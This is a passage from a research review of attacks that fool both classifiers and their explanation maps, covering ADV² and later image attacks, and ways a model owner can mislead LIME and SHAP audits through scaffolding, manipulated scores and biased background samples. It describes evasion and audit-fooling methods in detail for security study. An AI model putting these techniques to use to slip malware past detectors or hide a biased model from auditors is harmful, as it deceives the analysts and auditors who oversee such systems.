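The method would certify that the map stays at (0, 0, 0) for every change shorter than 1/7, and the certificate would be valid even though the file is malicious. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes the same objection to existing training methods, which keep explanations stable without ensuring that the model relies on the right features.

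A defender could instead require the map to change by more than some threshold whenever the predicted class changes. This would stop attackers from keeping the original map, but Noppel and Wressnegger warn that it would benefit a dual attacker who wants a different map. They leave open how far the requirements for different attackers conflict. The toy detector with IG already meets this rule for the pair (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). When the predicted class changes, the map changes by 5 and matches the map of a benign file.

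## Experiments on image classifiers

The toy detector has three features, and one move defeats both the detector and its IG map. Zhang and colleagues tested whether joint attacks also work on two large image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, which have 50 and 169 layers. Both sort pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and choose the right class for about 77 to 78% of pictures.

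For each classifier, the researchers drew 1,000 test pictures at random from those it labelled correctly. Their attack, ADV², had to give every picture a randomly chosen wrong label while keeping the picture's original map. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD, which ignores the map, under the same limit.

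### Attacking four interpreters

ADV² lowers a prediction loss and an interpretation loss together. To do this, it must calculate how a small change to the image would change the interpreter's map, which is harder for some interpreters than others.

CAM is the easiest. Its map comes from the network's last convolutional layer, where each of many channels responds to some visual pattern at each position. If $a_k(i,j)$ is the response of channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*), and $w_{k,c}$ is the weight of that channel in the score of class *c*, the map is

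$$m_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k(i,j)$$

PGD can follow the gradient of this formula directly. The map's entries add up to roughly the score of class *c* before the network converts scores into probabilities, so CAM has a form of completeness. This property does not protect the original map, because the interpreter explains whichever class the classifier picks.

Gradient saliency takes more work, because it needs the smooth approximation to the ReLU mentioned earlier. The ReLU's own gradient is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. During the search, ADV² replaces it with

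$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant such as 0.0001. At *z* = 0.1, *h* is 0.995 instead of 1, so the map hardly changes. But the slope of *h* there is about 0.1 instead of 0, which gives the search a direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues also had to stop the classifier from becoming completely certain of the wrong label partway through, because the prediction loss then has no gradient either. They solved this by aiming for a probability slightly below 100%.

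RTS, the neural network that predicts maps, consists of an encoder, which is a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and a second part that turns the encoder's output into a mask over the picture. Comparing only the finished masks gave the attack too little guidance, so Zhang and colleagues added a third loss, which compares the encoder's output for the altered picture with its output for the target class.

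MASK was the hardest to attack because it has no formula for its map. For every picture, it runs a search of its own for a small region that the classifier needs, replacing parts of the picture with noise and watching the class probability fall. The attacker's search therefore contains another search:

$$\min_x\; \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(x, m_*(x)\big) \qquad \text{subject to } m_*(x) = \arg\min_m\, \ell_{\mathrm{map}}(m; x)$$

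The inner problem is MASK's search for the best map of picture *x*, and the outer problem is the attacker's search for the best picture. Solving the inner problem after every change to the picture would take too long, so ADV² keeps a running estimate of the map. It alternates between improving the estimate for the current picture and changing the picture while predicting how the map will change. The estimate drifts away from MASK's real output over time, so every 50 rounds the attack runs MASK and starts again from that output.

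### How often the attack worked

ADV² changed the label to the chosen one in 96 to 100% of trials, and the classifiers gave the wrong label an average probability of at least 98%. Ordinary PGD succeeded every time, so controlling the map as well lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. The table also gives the average L1 distance between the maps before and after each attack, divided by the number of pixels.

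| Interpreter | Label changed, ResNet / DenseNet | Map distance on ResNet, PGD / ADV² | Map distance on DenseNet, PGD / ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 100% / 100% | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.26 / 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues report a reduction in distance of more than 60% for every interpreter. The rounded figures are consistent with this for CAM, MASK and RTS, but for gradient saliency the reduction they imply is about 60% on ResNet and 55% on DenseNet.

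The second measure was overlap. The researchers applied a threshold to each map to get a set of highlighted pixels, then divided the number highlighted in both maps by the number highlighted in either. ADV² scored above 0.5 with every interpreter. On ResNet it reached 0.65 with MASK and 0.93 with RTS.

The pass mark of 0.5 comes from object detection, where it is the threshold for counting an object as found in roughly the right place. It is lenient for a forgery, because two highlighted areas of equal size with an overlap of 0.5 share only two thirds of their pixels, compared with about four fifths at 0.65.

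The near-perfect result on RTS is less impressive than it looks, because ADV² only has to fool the classifier without disturbing the separate network that produces the map. Once trained, RTS generates its maps without using the classifier, so a wrong label has no direct effect on the map. Ordinary PGD still disturbs the map, presumably because the RTS encoder resembles the classifier and the same noise disrupts both.

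The attack's overlap scores were lowest against gradient saliency, although its L1 distances there were among the smallest. The two measures can disagree when a map consists of scattered bright points, because most pixels are close to zero before and after the attack, so the average distance is small even if the bright points have moved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient saliency is harder to fool because the attack follows the gradient to change the label, and it is hard to do that while leaving the gradient unchanged. Their inequality for IG, which relates the change in prediction to the size of a map, supports this explanation.

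They also tried Grad-CAM, a variant of CAM that replaces the final layer's weights with averaged gradients. ADV² again changed every label, and the average map distance was 0.07, compared with 0.22 for PGD.

### Maps chosen at random

Keeping a picture's own map is the easier half of what ADV² promises. The random-target tests behind the prediction-interpretation gap also measured how well an attacker can impose a new one. With a random rectangle or circle as the target, the attack on ResNet changed the label in 99 to 100% of trials, but its control over the map depended on the interpreter:

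| Interpreter | Distance from the target map | Distance from the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

With CAM and RTS, the attacker could put the highlighted area almost anywhere. Gradient saliency was much harder to control. Its forged maps were only somewhat closer to the target than to the original. Their distance from the target was 0.10, the same distance that ordinary PGD moves this interpreter's maps on ResNet, and Zhang and colleagues describe PGD's maps as easy to identify. Gradient saliency normally produces scattered points, so a solid patch is an unusual target for it, and this test may understate what an attacker could do with a more natural one.

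The tests with maps borrowed from pictures of an unrelated class used more natural targets. Every label changed with all four interpreters, and the resulting maps were closer to the borrowed ones than to the originals.

Of the image experiments, this one most resembles the malware author's problem, because the target map comes from a real sample. It is harder in one respect, because ADV² had to combine a mismatched label and map. The malware author wants the label "benign" and a benign file's map, which already belong together.

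### Skin lesions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the main test on a medical task. The classifier, which placed highly in a 2018 competition on skin lesion images, sorts pictures into seven diseases and scores 82% on a weighted measure of accuracy. ADV² reached an overlap above 0.62 with every interpreter. Compared with PGD, it reduced the average map distance from 0.19 to 0.06 for gradient saliency, from 0.25 to 0.06 for CAM, from 0.23 to 0.08 for MASK and from 0.15 to 0.02 for RTS.

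The result shows that the attack does not depend on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It is weaker evidence about medical practice, because the researchers judged the maps with the same pixel measures and by looking at examples themselves. A dermatologist might notice a small shift at a lesion's border that hardly affects the overlap score, or overlook a large shift elsewhere.

The researchers also rebuilt ADV² on a method that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Its maps were again much closer to the originals than those of the plain pixel-moving attack. MASK resisted this version best, although gradient saliency had been the most resistant to brightness changes. An interpreter's resistance therefore depends partly on what the attacker can change, so the ranking from one kind of input may not hold for another.

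### Showing a forged map to a second interpreter

An attacker may not know which interpreter the analyst uses. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues altered pictures to fool one interpreter, then explained them with each of the others. The figures are average distances from the original map on ResNet, so a low number means the attacker successfully forged the explanation.

| Map drawn by | Attack on gradient saliency | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | PGD |
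|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The value in each row is lowest where the attack and the interpreter match. Elsewhere, the forged maps are mostly about as far from the originals as PGD's maps are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between interpreters "seems low".

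There are exceptions in both directions. Pictures made to fool CAM also disturbed MASK and RTS less than PGD pictures did, so fooling CAM helps an attacker somewhat with the other two. Pictures made to fool MASK did far worse on RTS than pictures made with no interpreter in mind (0.74 against 0.22). An analyst with a second interpreter would find them unusually easy to spot, unless the attacker had prepared for that interpreter too.

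Later work disputes the general finding. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, report that images made against one interpreter achieve the attacker's aim on another "in most cases", and that their own attacks transfer much better than ADV². The wrong label doesn't depend on which interpreter the analyst uses, so only a comparison of the interpreters' maps can settle this disagreement. If the newer attacks do transfer better, a likely reason is that they add less noise, so there is less of it to show up in any interpreter's map.

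### Noise on the edges

The two attacks from that study, AdvEdge and AdvEdge+, keep ADV²'s objective but change where the noise goes. People notice speckles on a clear sky more easily than along the outline of a tree. The attacks therefore use a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, to find edges, and they concentrate the noise on edges inside the area the map highlights.

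AdvEdge multiplies each step of the search by the edge weights *E*(*x*):

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x_0)}\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\, E(x_0) \odot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(x^{(i)})\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel's step is multiplied by that pixel's weight. AdvEdge+ sets each weight to 0 or 1, with a cut-off at 0.1, so pixels away from an edge do not change at all.

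Abdukhamidov and colleagues used the same four interpreters as Zhang and colleagues, with ResNet and DenseNet classifiers and full access to both the classifiers and the interpreters. They report that both attacks changed labels as often as ADV², left maps closer to the originals and needed less noise. A tighter limit on the attacker did not reduce success. Images evidently leave more room for manipulation than ADV² uses, so it is risky to assume that any given restriction will stop a joint attack.

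### Attackers who can only send queries

A criminal attacking a commercial product will rarely have full access to it. Two groups have published attacks that only require querying the system. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes its attack as the first attempt. *Black-box and Target-specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Juraev and colleagues, 2022) adapts AdvEdge to work with queries alone.

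A later version of the AdvEdge method comes with detailed figures. In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) give the attacker the target classifier's scores and no access to its interpreter. The attacker also has a substitute, another classifier whose internals are open. The attack has two stages:

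1. The attacker runs AdvEdge against the substitute and the substitute's interpreter, which produces a small set of altered pictures.
2. A genetic algorithm improves the set. It picks two pictures at random, asks the target classifier to score both, and mixes the better one with the worse one. It then makes a few random changes and puts the result in place of the worse picture. The search stops when the target gives a wrong label, or after 50,000 queries.

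The researchers tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, with CAM as the only interpreter. With DenseNet as the substitute and ResNet as the target, the attack changed every label and used 189 queries on average. With the two models swapped, it changed 99% of labels with 210 queries.

The genetic algorithm in the second stage uses no maps and rewards pictures only for misleading the classifier, so any similarity between maps has to carry over from the first stage. Abdukhamidov and colleagues mix the worse picture into each new one partly because choosing only the most effective pictures tends to spoil the maps. They report that the target's CAM maps still looked very similar to the originals.

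This attacker knows more than "query-only" suggests. The substitute was trained on the same 1.2 million pictures as the target, and the attacker already knows which interpreter the target uses. Explanation maps for two classifiers with the same training data will often highlight the same object, so an attack that preserves the map on one has a good chance of preserving it on the other. An attacker who guessed the interpreter wrongly would also face the transfer problem shown in Zhang and colleagues' table.

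The goal was also easier than in ADV². Any of 999 wrong labels counted as success, so it was enough for a photograph of one breed of dog to be classified as another breed. A malware detector has only two labels, and the attacker needs malware to be labelled benign, which is the error the designers worked hardest to prevent. An average of about 200 queries on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how many a malware author would need.

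### Patches

All the attacks described so far spread faint changes over a whole picture. An adversarial patch instead covers a small area with a conspicuous pattern and leaves every other pixel unchanged. An attacker could print the pattern and stick it on an object, without access to the digital image.

An ordinary adversarial patch misleads the classifier by being the most important part of the image, so an interpreter highlights it and helps the defender find it. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya et al., 2019) presents patches that change both the prediction and what Grad-CAM highlights as its cause, so the map no longer reveals the patch.

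Patches resemble malicious changes to software more closely than faint noise does. A malware author often has to leave the working code untouched but can add new material. Similarly, a patch leaves most of the picture unchanged and replaces a small part with pixels of any brightness. The result shows that an interpreter can fail to highlight the part of an input that decides the label, even when all the manipulation is in one place.

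### One perturbation for many pictures

ADV² runs about a thousand steps for each picture. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead looked for a single noise pattern that would work on most pictures, including ones the attacker had never seen. They call it a joint universal adversarial perturbation (JUAP).

The researchers train a neural network to turn random numbers into a noise pattern. They add the pattern to many training pictures, measure how well it misleads the classifier and how far it moves the maps, and adjust the network. The training loss is

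$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{classifier}},\, \delta\} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{interpreter}}$$

The first term falls as the classifier's mistakes increase. Once it drops below the threshold $\delta$, the maximum keeps it constant, and training focuses on the maps. Ning and colleagues introduced this switch because the two aims conflict. Noise changes the label most effectively in the parts of a picture that matter most, which are also the parts an interpreter highlights.

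Training the perturbation requires full access to the classifier and the interpreter. Afterwards, an attacker can add it to any new picture without making queries. The researchers tested two classifiers (ResNet18 and DenseNet121), three interpreters (CAM, Grad-CAM and RTS) and three image datasets. The perturbations changed 76 to 85% of labels on ImageNet, 76 to 85% on chest X-rays and 45 to 56% on the Intel dataset of landscape and city pictures. Universal perturbations that ignore the interpreter changed labels about as often (77 to 80%, 75 to 84% and 47 to 53%, respectively).

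JUAP preserved the original maps slightly better than the two ordinary universal perturbations did. On ImageNet with DenseNet121 and CAM, its overlap with the original maps was 0.63, compared with 0.52 and 0.59 for the others. With Grad-CAM, JUAP scored 0.49 to 0.51, compared with 0.36 and 0.46. Overlap was highest with RTS, at up to 0.74 for JUAP, compared with 0.60 and 0.68.

Under Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, the maps that ordinary perturbations produce with CAM and RTS already count as plausible. But Ning and colleagues present examples of these same maps as visibly different from the originals, and use them to argue that an interpreter can expose universal perturbations. These two conclusions can't both be right, and the threshold is more likely to be wrong.

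The X-rays are the most relevant part of this study for security, because their classifier has only two labels, pneumonia and normal. The attack still changed about four in five labels, so joint attacks do not need a thousand classes to work. But with CAM the overlap was only 0.53 to 0.54, so using one pattern for every picture forged the explanations less well.

### Vision transformers

The classifiers above are convolutional networks, which analyse an image by starting from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes them through a series of blocks, each with an attention mechanism that sets how much every patch draws on every other. Researchers have often found transformers harder to fool. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad et al., 2025) examines whether this extends to joint attacks.

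The experiments used two interpreters built for transformers. The first, Transformer Interpreter, combines the attention in each block with gradients to trace relevance back to the image patches. The second, IA-RED², runs inside the classifier. It scores each patch by how informative it is, and later blocks ignore patches that score below a threshold such as 0.5.

Their attack, AdViT, connects every block of the transformer to the final layer that chooses a label, which normally receives input only from the last block. It pushes all the resulting predictions away from the correct label, while a second loss keeps the map close to the original. With full access, it changed the label of all 1,000 test pictures on nine transformers, and the average overlap with the original maps was above 0.8 for both interpreters. It took 20 steps, compared with about a thousand for ADV², but any wrong label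 counted as a success for AdViT.

IA-RED² resisted the attack better than Transformer Interpreter on DeiT, a family of transformers. The average probability of the wrong label was 36 to 45% with IA-RED² and 65 to 78% with Transformer Interpreter. IA-RED² takes part in the classifier's decision, which may make it harder to separate from the classifier. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account of why joint attacks work. The protection is unreliable, however, because the wrong label still reached a probability of 93 to 95% with IA-RED² on the two ViT models.

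Without queries, images made on one transformer changed 15 to 86% of labels on another, with the highest rates between closely related models. Adding the genetic algorithm raised this to 82 to 100%, with an average of 120 to 197 queries. For comparison, Square, a query-only attack that ignores the interpreter, changed 87 to 89% of labels with 405 to 420 queries. Its maps overlapped the originals by about 0.4, against about 0.8 for AdViT. AdViT needed fewer queries in large part because it uses a substitute model, which Square does not.

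The researchers also attacked four publicly available models, originally from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind, through their programming interfaces. Pictures made on a DeiT model changed 22 to 47% of labels without any queries to the attacked models. With the genetic algorithm and about 200 queries per picture, they changed 73 to 100%. Abdukhamidov and colleagues give no map scores for these four models, so the test shows that the attack can evade classifiers in realistic conditions, but not whether it would also have fooled the explanations.

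### Explanations that support the wrong label

Most of these attacks preserve the original map. If a classifier labels a picture of a dog as a bus, a map that still highlights the dog may look suspicious to a careful viewer. In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (2026), Zheng, Li and Liu set out to produce a map that seems to justify the mistake.

A-SAGE, an attack on vision transformers, first finds the patches that matter most to the correct label. It then lowers the importance of those patches and raises the importance of the rest, spreads the network's attention as widely as possible, and pushes the prediction away from the correct class. The attacker has full access to a substitute model and sends no queries to the target. Each pixel can change by at most 16/255, twice the limit in ADV².

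Pictures made with the transformer CaiT-S as the substitute changed 79 to 92% of labels on seven other transformers and 50% on ResNet-50. With ViT-B as the substitute, they changed only 38 to 51% on other transformers and 22% on ResNet-50, less than several attacks designed without regard to the explanation did.

Attacking the explanation map also improved evasion. With DeiT-Dis as the substitute, average success on other transformers rose from 76% with the classification loss alone to 83% with both explanation losses added. In ADV², the two aims conflict because the label has to change while the map stays the same. In A-SAGE, both move away from the original, so progress on one helps the other. The same might be true for a malware author, who has to change both the malicious file's label and its incriminating map.

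The evidence that the new maps support the wrong label is weak. In the main example, the classifier labels a cup of espresso "eggnog" and the map moves to the pale froth, which suits the new label. But on another model, the attention spreads into the background. The average similarity between old and new maps was close to zero, which shows that they differ but not whether the new ones are convincing. The attack's objective doesn't specify what a map of eggnog should look like. Zhang and colleagues' test with borrowed maps is stronger evidence that an attacker can choose a believable explanation.

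### Counting labels and maps separately

The studies differ widely in the attacker's access and effort:

| Attack | Access | Queries per picture | Labels changed | Average overlap with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV² (Zhang and colleagues) | Full | None | 96–100% | Above 0.5 |
| Query-only AdvEdge (Abdukhamidov and colleagues) | Target's scores and a substitute | 189–210 | 99–100% | Shown only as a graph |
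| JUAP (Ning and colleagues) | Full, during training | None | 45–85% | 0.49–0.85 on DenseNet121 |
| AdViT (Abdukhamidov and colleagues) | Full | None | 100% | Above 0.8 |
| AdViT with a genetic algorithm (Abdukhamidov and colleagues) | Target's scores and a substitute | 120–197 | 82–100% | About 0.8 |
| A-SAGE (Zheng and colleagues) | A substitute only | None | 17–92% on other models | Aims for a different map |

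In every row, success means a wrong label. The studies average the similarity of the maps separately, and none of them reports how many pictures fooled both the classifier and the interpreter. If an attack changes 98% of labels and 80% of its maps exceed some standard of similarity, between 78% and 80% of the pictures fool both. An average overlap of 0.65 does not show whether 80% or 95% of the maps exceed the standard, because a few very similar maps can offset several dissimilar ones.

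This is the most important figure for a defender, because each bad forgery is a chance to catch the attacker. It matters less to an attacker with full access, who can check a picture's map before using the picture and discard it if the map looks wrong. A query-only attacker who cannot see the target's maps cannot do this.

### From pixels to files and flows

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Under ADV²'s limit, the attacker can move each number up or down by about 8 brightness steps, independently of the others, and the result is always a valid picture. The image experiments show that an attacker with this much freedom and full access can control the label and the map almost separately. The results agree across different classifiers, interpreters and research groups, so this finding is hard to doubt.

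An attacker cannot change files and network flows as freely as pixels. The features of a flow depend on one another, so sending more packets also increases the number of bytes and usually the duration. An attack on an image can also combine thousands of tiny pixel changes, while changing one of the Android detector's yes-or-no features may greatly alter both the score and the explanation map.

Most of these studies also count high overlap with the original map as a success, but it would be a failure for a malicious file. Only the tests with chosen target maps avoid this problem.

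The malware author has more freedom in one respect. Nobody checks a program against an earlier version that only its author has seen, so the author can add as much material as the file format allows.

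## Experiments on LIME and SHAP

Most of the image interpreters above compute their maps from a network's gradients or internal layers. LIME and Kernel SHAP compute theirs from the classifier's scores on many altered copies of the input, so anyone who controls those scores or the choice of copies can control the map.

To explain a picture, LIME makes copies with some regions covered in grey or black, and many of these copies resemble nothing in the real world. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) object in *POMELO* that a classifier's response to a grey patch shows only how it reacts to grey patches. Training does not prepare a network for such inputs, so its scores on them may have little to do with how it treats real ones.

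The maps also vary without an attack. LIME draws a new set of copies on every run, which is why *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. SHAP's approximations are sensitive to correlated features and to the sample of data. SHAP fills in "missing" features from background data, a set of reference records used instead of a single baseline. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the background set has more than 100 records, common SHAP tools draw 100 at random, so the map depends partly on which records are drawn.

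A dishonest model owner can change the classifier, its scores or the background data, but a malware author can usually change only the file. Noppel treats manipulating inputs, datasets, models and whole systems as separate threat models, and results for one do not automatically hold for another.

### Scaffolding

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company whose model discriminates by race or gender. An auditor can send inputs to the model and explain its outputs with LIME or SHAP, but cannot look inside. The company prepares for the audit in three steps:

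1. It builds a biased model *f*, which makes the decisions it wants, and a harmless model $\psi$, which uses only features that nobody would object to.
2. It alters real records in the way LIME or SHAP would, and trains a detector to tell the altered copies from real records.
3. It combines the parts into one model *e*, in which the detector decides whether *f* or $\psi$ produces the output.

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

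Slack and colleagues call this scaffolding. Real applicants receive the biased decisions, but most of the scores that LIME and SHAP use come from $\psi$, so their explanations mostly describe $\psi$.

The main test used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants labeled as high or low risk of reoffending. The biased model used only race. When LIME and SHAP explained it directly, both ranked race as the most important feature. The harmless model used one or two invented features unrelated to the outcome. After scaffolding, these features largely replaced race at the top of the rankings.

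Slack and colleagues obtained similar results on two other datasets. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and its biased model relied on the racial make-up of the population. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Its biased model used gender, and the harmless one used the size of the loan payments relative to income. The disguise barely changed the decisions on real records. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe the agreement between the scaffolded and biased models on these records as near-perfect.

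How well scaffolding works depends on the detector. Suppose a record has a race feature *r*, a harmless feature *u*, and five pairs of features that always agree in real records, such as "has a criminal record" and "has at least one conviction". The model outputs *r* if all five pairs agree and *u* otherwise. Take a record in which every feature is 1, and a baseline of zeros. The model's decision on this record depends only on *r*, but most altered copies have at least one pair that disagrees, so the model outputs *u* for them.

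| Pairs available to the detector | LIME's weight on *r* and *u* | SHAP's weight on *r* and *u* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| One | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Five | 0.03 and 0.97 | 0.21 and 0.79 |

The LIME figures come from weighting every copy equally. SHAP is harder to fool here because it gives more weight to copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features, and in those copies the two features in a pair are more likely to be both kept or both removed. Both methods assign zero to the paired features, so neither map shows any sign of the detector.

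Warnecke and colleagues point out that in this attack the attacker must intervene in how the system classifies the altered copies. They consider this as difficult as obtaining the inside knowledge that white-box attacks need. A model's owner can already do this, but a malware author normally cannot.

Scaffolding would also not get malware past a detector. Baniecki and Biecek define this type of attack as one in which the manipulated model makes about the same predictions as the original on every real input. The detector therefore still catches the files it caught before. The attack better suits a security supplier who wants to hide what its product relies on. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) examines such manipulations in cybersecurity applications.

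### Scores that LIME reads and users ignore

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) argues that LIME's explanations would still be unreliable even if an auditor ruled out scaffolding by verifying that every score comes from the model in question. The paper's attack, Makrut, changes the model itself. It exploits the difference between the hard label, which is the class the model chooses, and the soft label, which is the probability behind that choice. LIME fits its linear model to the soft labels.

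A detector with two features, *a* and *b*, and a threshold of 0.5 illustrates the gap. Feature *a* alone decides the label. The table gives three sets of scores for the four copies LIME could make of a file that has both features.

| Features kept in the copy | Label | Original score | Flattened score | Disguised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | malicious | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| *a* only | malicious | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
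| *b* only | benign | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| neither | benign | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| **LIME's map (*a*, *b*)** | | (0.90, 0) | (0.02, 0) | (0.50, 0.48) |

All three versions give the same labels. Flattening the scores leaves an almost empty map, and disguising them makes an irrelevant feature look nearly as important as the decisive one.

Makrut pursues both goals on real networks. It can make explanations uninformative for the whole model, or "fairwash" an unfair model by hiding the features that decide its outputs. A third version is a backdoor that produces a chosen explanation only when the input contains a trigger.

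If LIME used only hard labels, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, it would return (1, 0) for all three sets of scores in the table. But a confident detector may give every altered copy the same label, which would leave LIME no differences to explain. An attacker who changes the model can also change its labels on unrealistic copies, as scaffolding does.

### Choosing SHAP's background data

Laberge and colleagues showed that a company can mislead a SHAP audit without changing the model. In their scenario, the auditor already knows that the model gives one group higher scores on average than another. The company says that legitimate differences between the groups explain the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, with records from the disadvantaged group as the inputs to explain and records from the favoured group as the background. By completeness,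 the average attributions sum to the gap. A large attribution for the sensitive feature, such as race, means that the model uses it directly.

The auditor has the model's scores for everyone, but for privacy reasons receives complete records for only a sample of people. The company picks the sample. It gives each possible background record $z_j$ a probability $\omega_j$ of selection and solves

$$\min_{\omega}\;\; \beta\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi_s(z_j) \;+\; \lambda\, W(\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{B}_\omega)$$

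Here $\phi_s(z_j)$ is the sensitive feature's average attribution when $z_j$ is the only background record. $\beta$ is the sign of the honest attribution (1 or −1), so reducing the first term moves the attribution towards zero. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's scores would have to move to turn the honest background's distribution $\mathcal{B}$ into the biased background's distribution $\mathcal{B}_\omega$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fraud harder to notice but reduces its effect.

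The auditor compares the scores in the sample with the scores for the whole group, using one statistical test for the shape of the distribution and another for its average. When the company draws its sample honestly, these tests raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 records. The attacks reduced the size of the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on customer data from a Portuguese bank. The median reduction was about 50% on US census incomes and on Communities and Crime, although individual attacks on those two datasets reached 90%. In one census example, gender went from having the most negative attribution to sixth place. The auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud.

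The auditor's tests fail partly because the company runs them itself before handing over the data and rejects any weighting that they would catch too often. The same tests systematically caught an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm to alter background records without keeping them realistic.

The tests also compare only scores, and the toy malware detector shows that this is a serious weakness. For the evading file (1,1,1), SHAP's map is (1.5, 1, −2.5) with the background file (0,0,0), and (0, 0, 0) with the background file (0,0,1). If nine tenths of the background consists of (0,0,1) files, the average map shrinks to (0.15, 0.1, −0.25). Both background files score 0, so comparing scores cannot reveal the change in their proportions, but comparing features would reveal it immediately.

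In this case, a security company that uses typical benign files as its background data could hide the evidence by accident, and a malware author would benefit without tampering with them.

### When the attacker controls only the input

The best-known attacks on LIME and SHAP mostly concern a dishonest model owner, so they do not by themselves show that an attacker can fake the explanation for a malicious file. That attacker faces an honest classifier, which scores the interpreter's altered copies of the file in the same way as any other input. To fool both the classifier and the interpreter, the file must receive a benign score, and the scores of its altered copies must produce a benign-looking explanation.

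In principle, the attacker can search for such a file without gradients by trying candidates and keeping those that lower the joint objective from the theory above. This takes many more queries than evasion alone, because LIME makes thousands of queries for a single map. Computing maps for 200 candidates takes hundreds of thousands of queries or more, though an attacker with a good copy of the classifier can run them privately. LIME is also random, so a map that looks benign on the attacker's computer may look different when the analyst runs LIME again.

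Published experiments show that changing only the input can change these explanations. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger and Chen, 2023) presents XAIFooler, an algorithm that attacks LIME on text classifiers. It makes small changes to a text that preserve its meaning and predicted class but alter LIME's ranking of the words. It compares rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to agreement near the top of the list. Burger and Chen first measured how much LIME's explanations vary without an attack, so that they would not mistake ordinary randomness for the attack's effect. XAIFooler changed the explanations far more than the methods they compared it with.

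*eXIAA* (2025) presents an image attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. It changes the maps produced by DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, without changing the predicted class. DeepLIFT SHAP works through the network's internal layers, so even this result is weak evidence about Kernel SHAP.

Both attacks leave the prediction unchanged, so neither would get a malicious file past a detector. The query-only joint attacks on images change the label, and Carmichael and Scheirer distinguish them from scaffolding because they work through the input. But the detailed results from Abdukhamidov and colleagues came from CAM and transformer interpreters. An attack that transfers from one classifier's CAM map to another's may not work on LIME or SHAP, which build their explanations from thousands of altered copies of the input. There is therefore little evidence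 outside security data for joint attacks on LIME and SHAP through the input alone.

However, a malware author may not always need a special attack to fool the explanation. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) used SHAP to measure how unusual ordinary evasion samples look. On the VideoTQ dataset, with gradient-boosted trees as the target, only 5.3% and 9.4% of the samples from two query-only attacks had abnormal SHAP values, compared with 51.4%, 90.3% and 64.3% for three attacks that transferred samples from another model. In another of the paper's comparisons, the query-only attacks produced a slightly higher number of abnormal SHAP values per sample than the transfer attacks.

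The low rates are a problem for a defender who relies on SHAP to expose evasion, because the attacks did not even try to control the explanation. They are weaker evidence that the maps would reassure an analyst, because the paper compares the evasion samples with unaltered samples, which may also be malicious.

The toy detector suggests how a file might weaken its own SHAP map. Suppose the detector knows *k* benign traits instead of one, and each subtracts 6 from the score:

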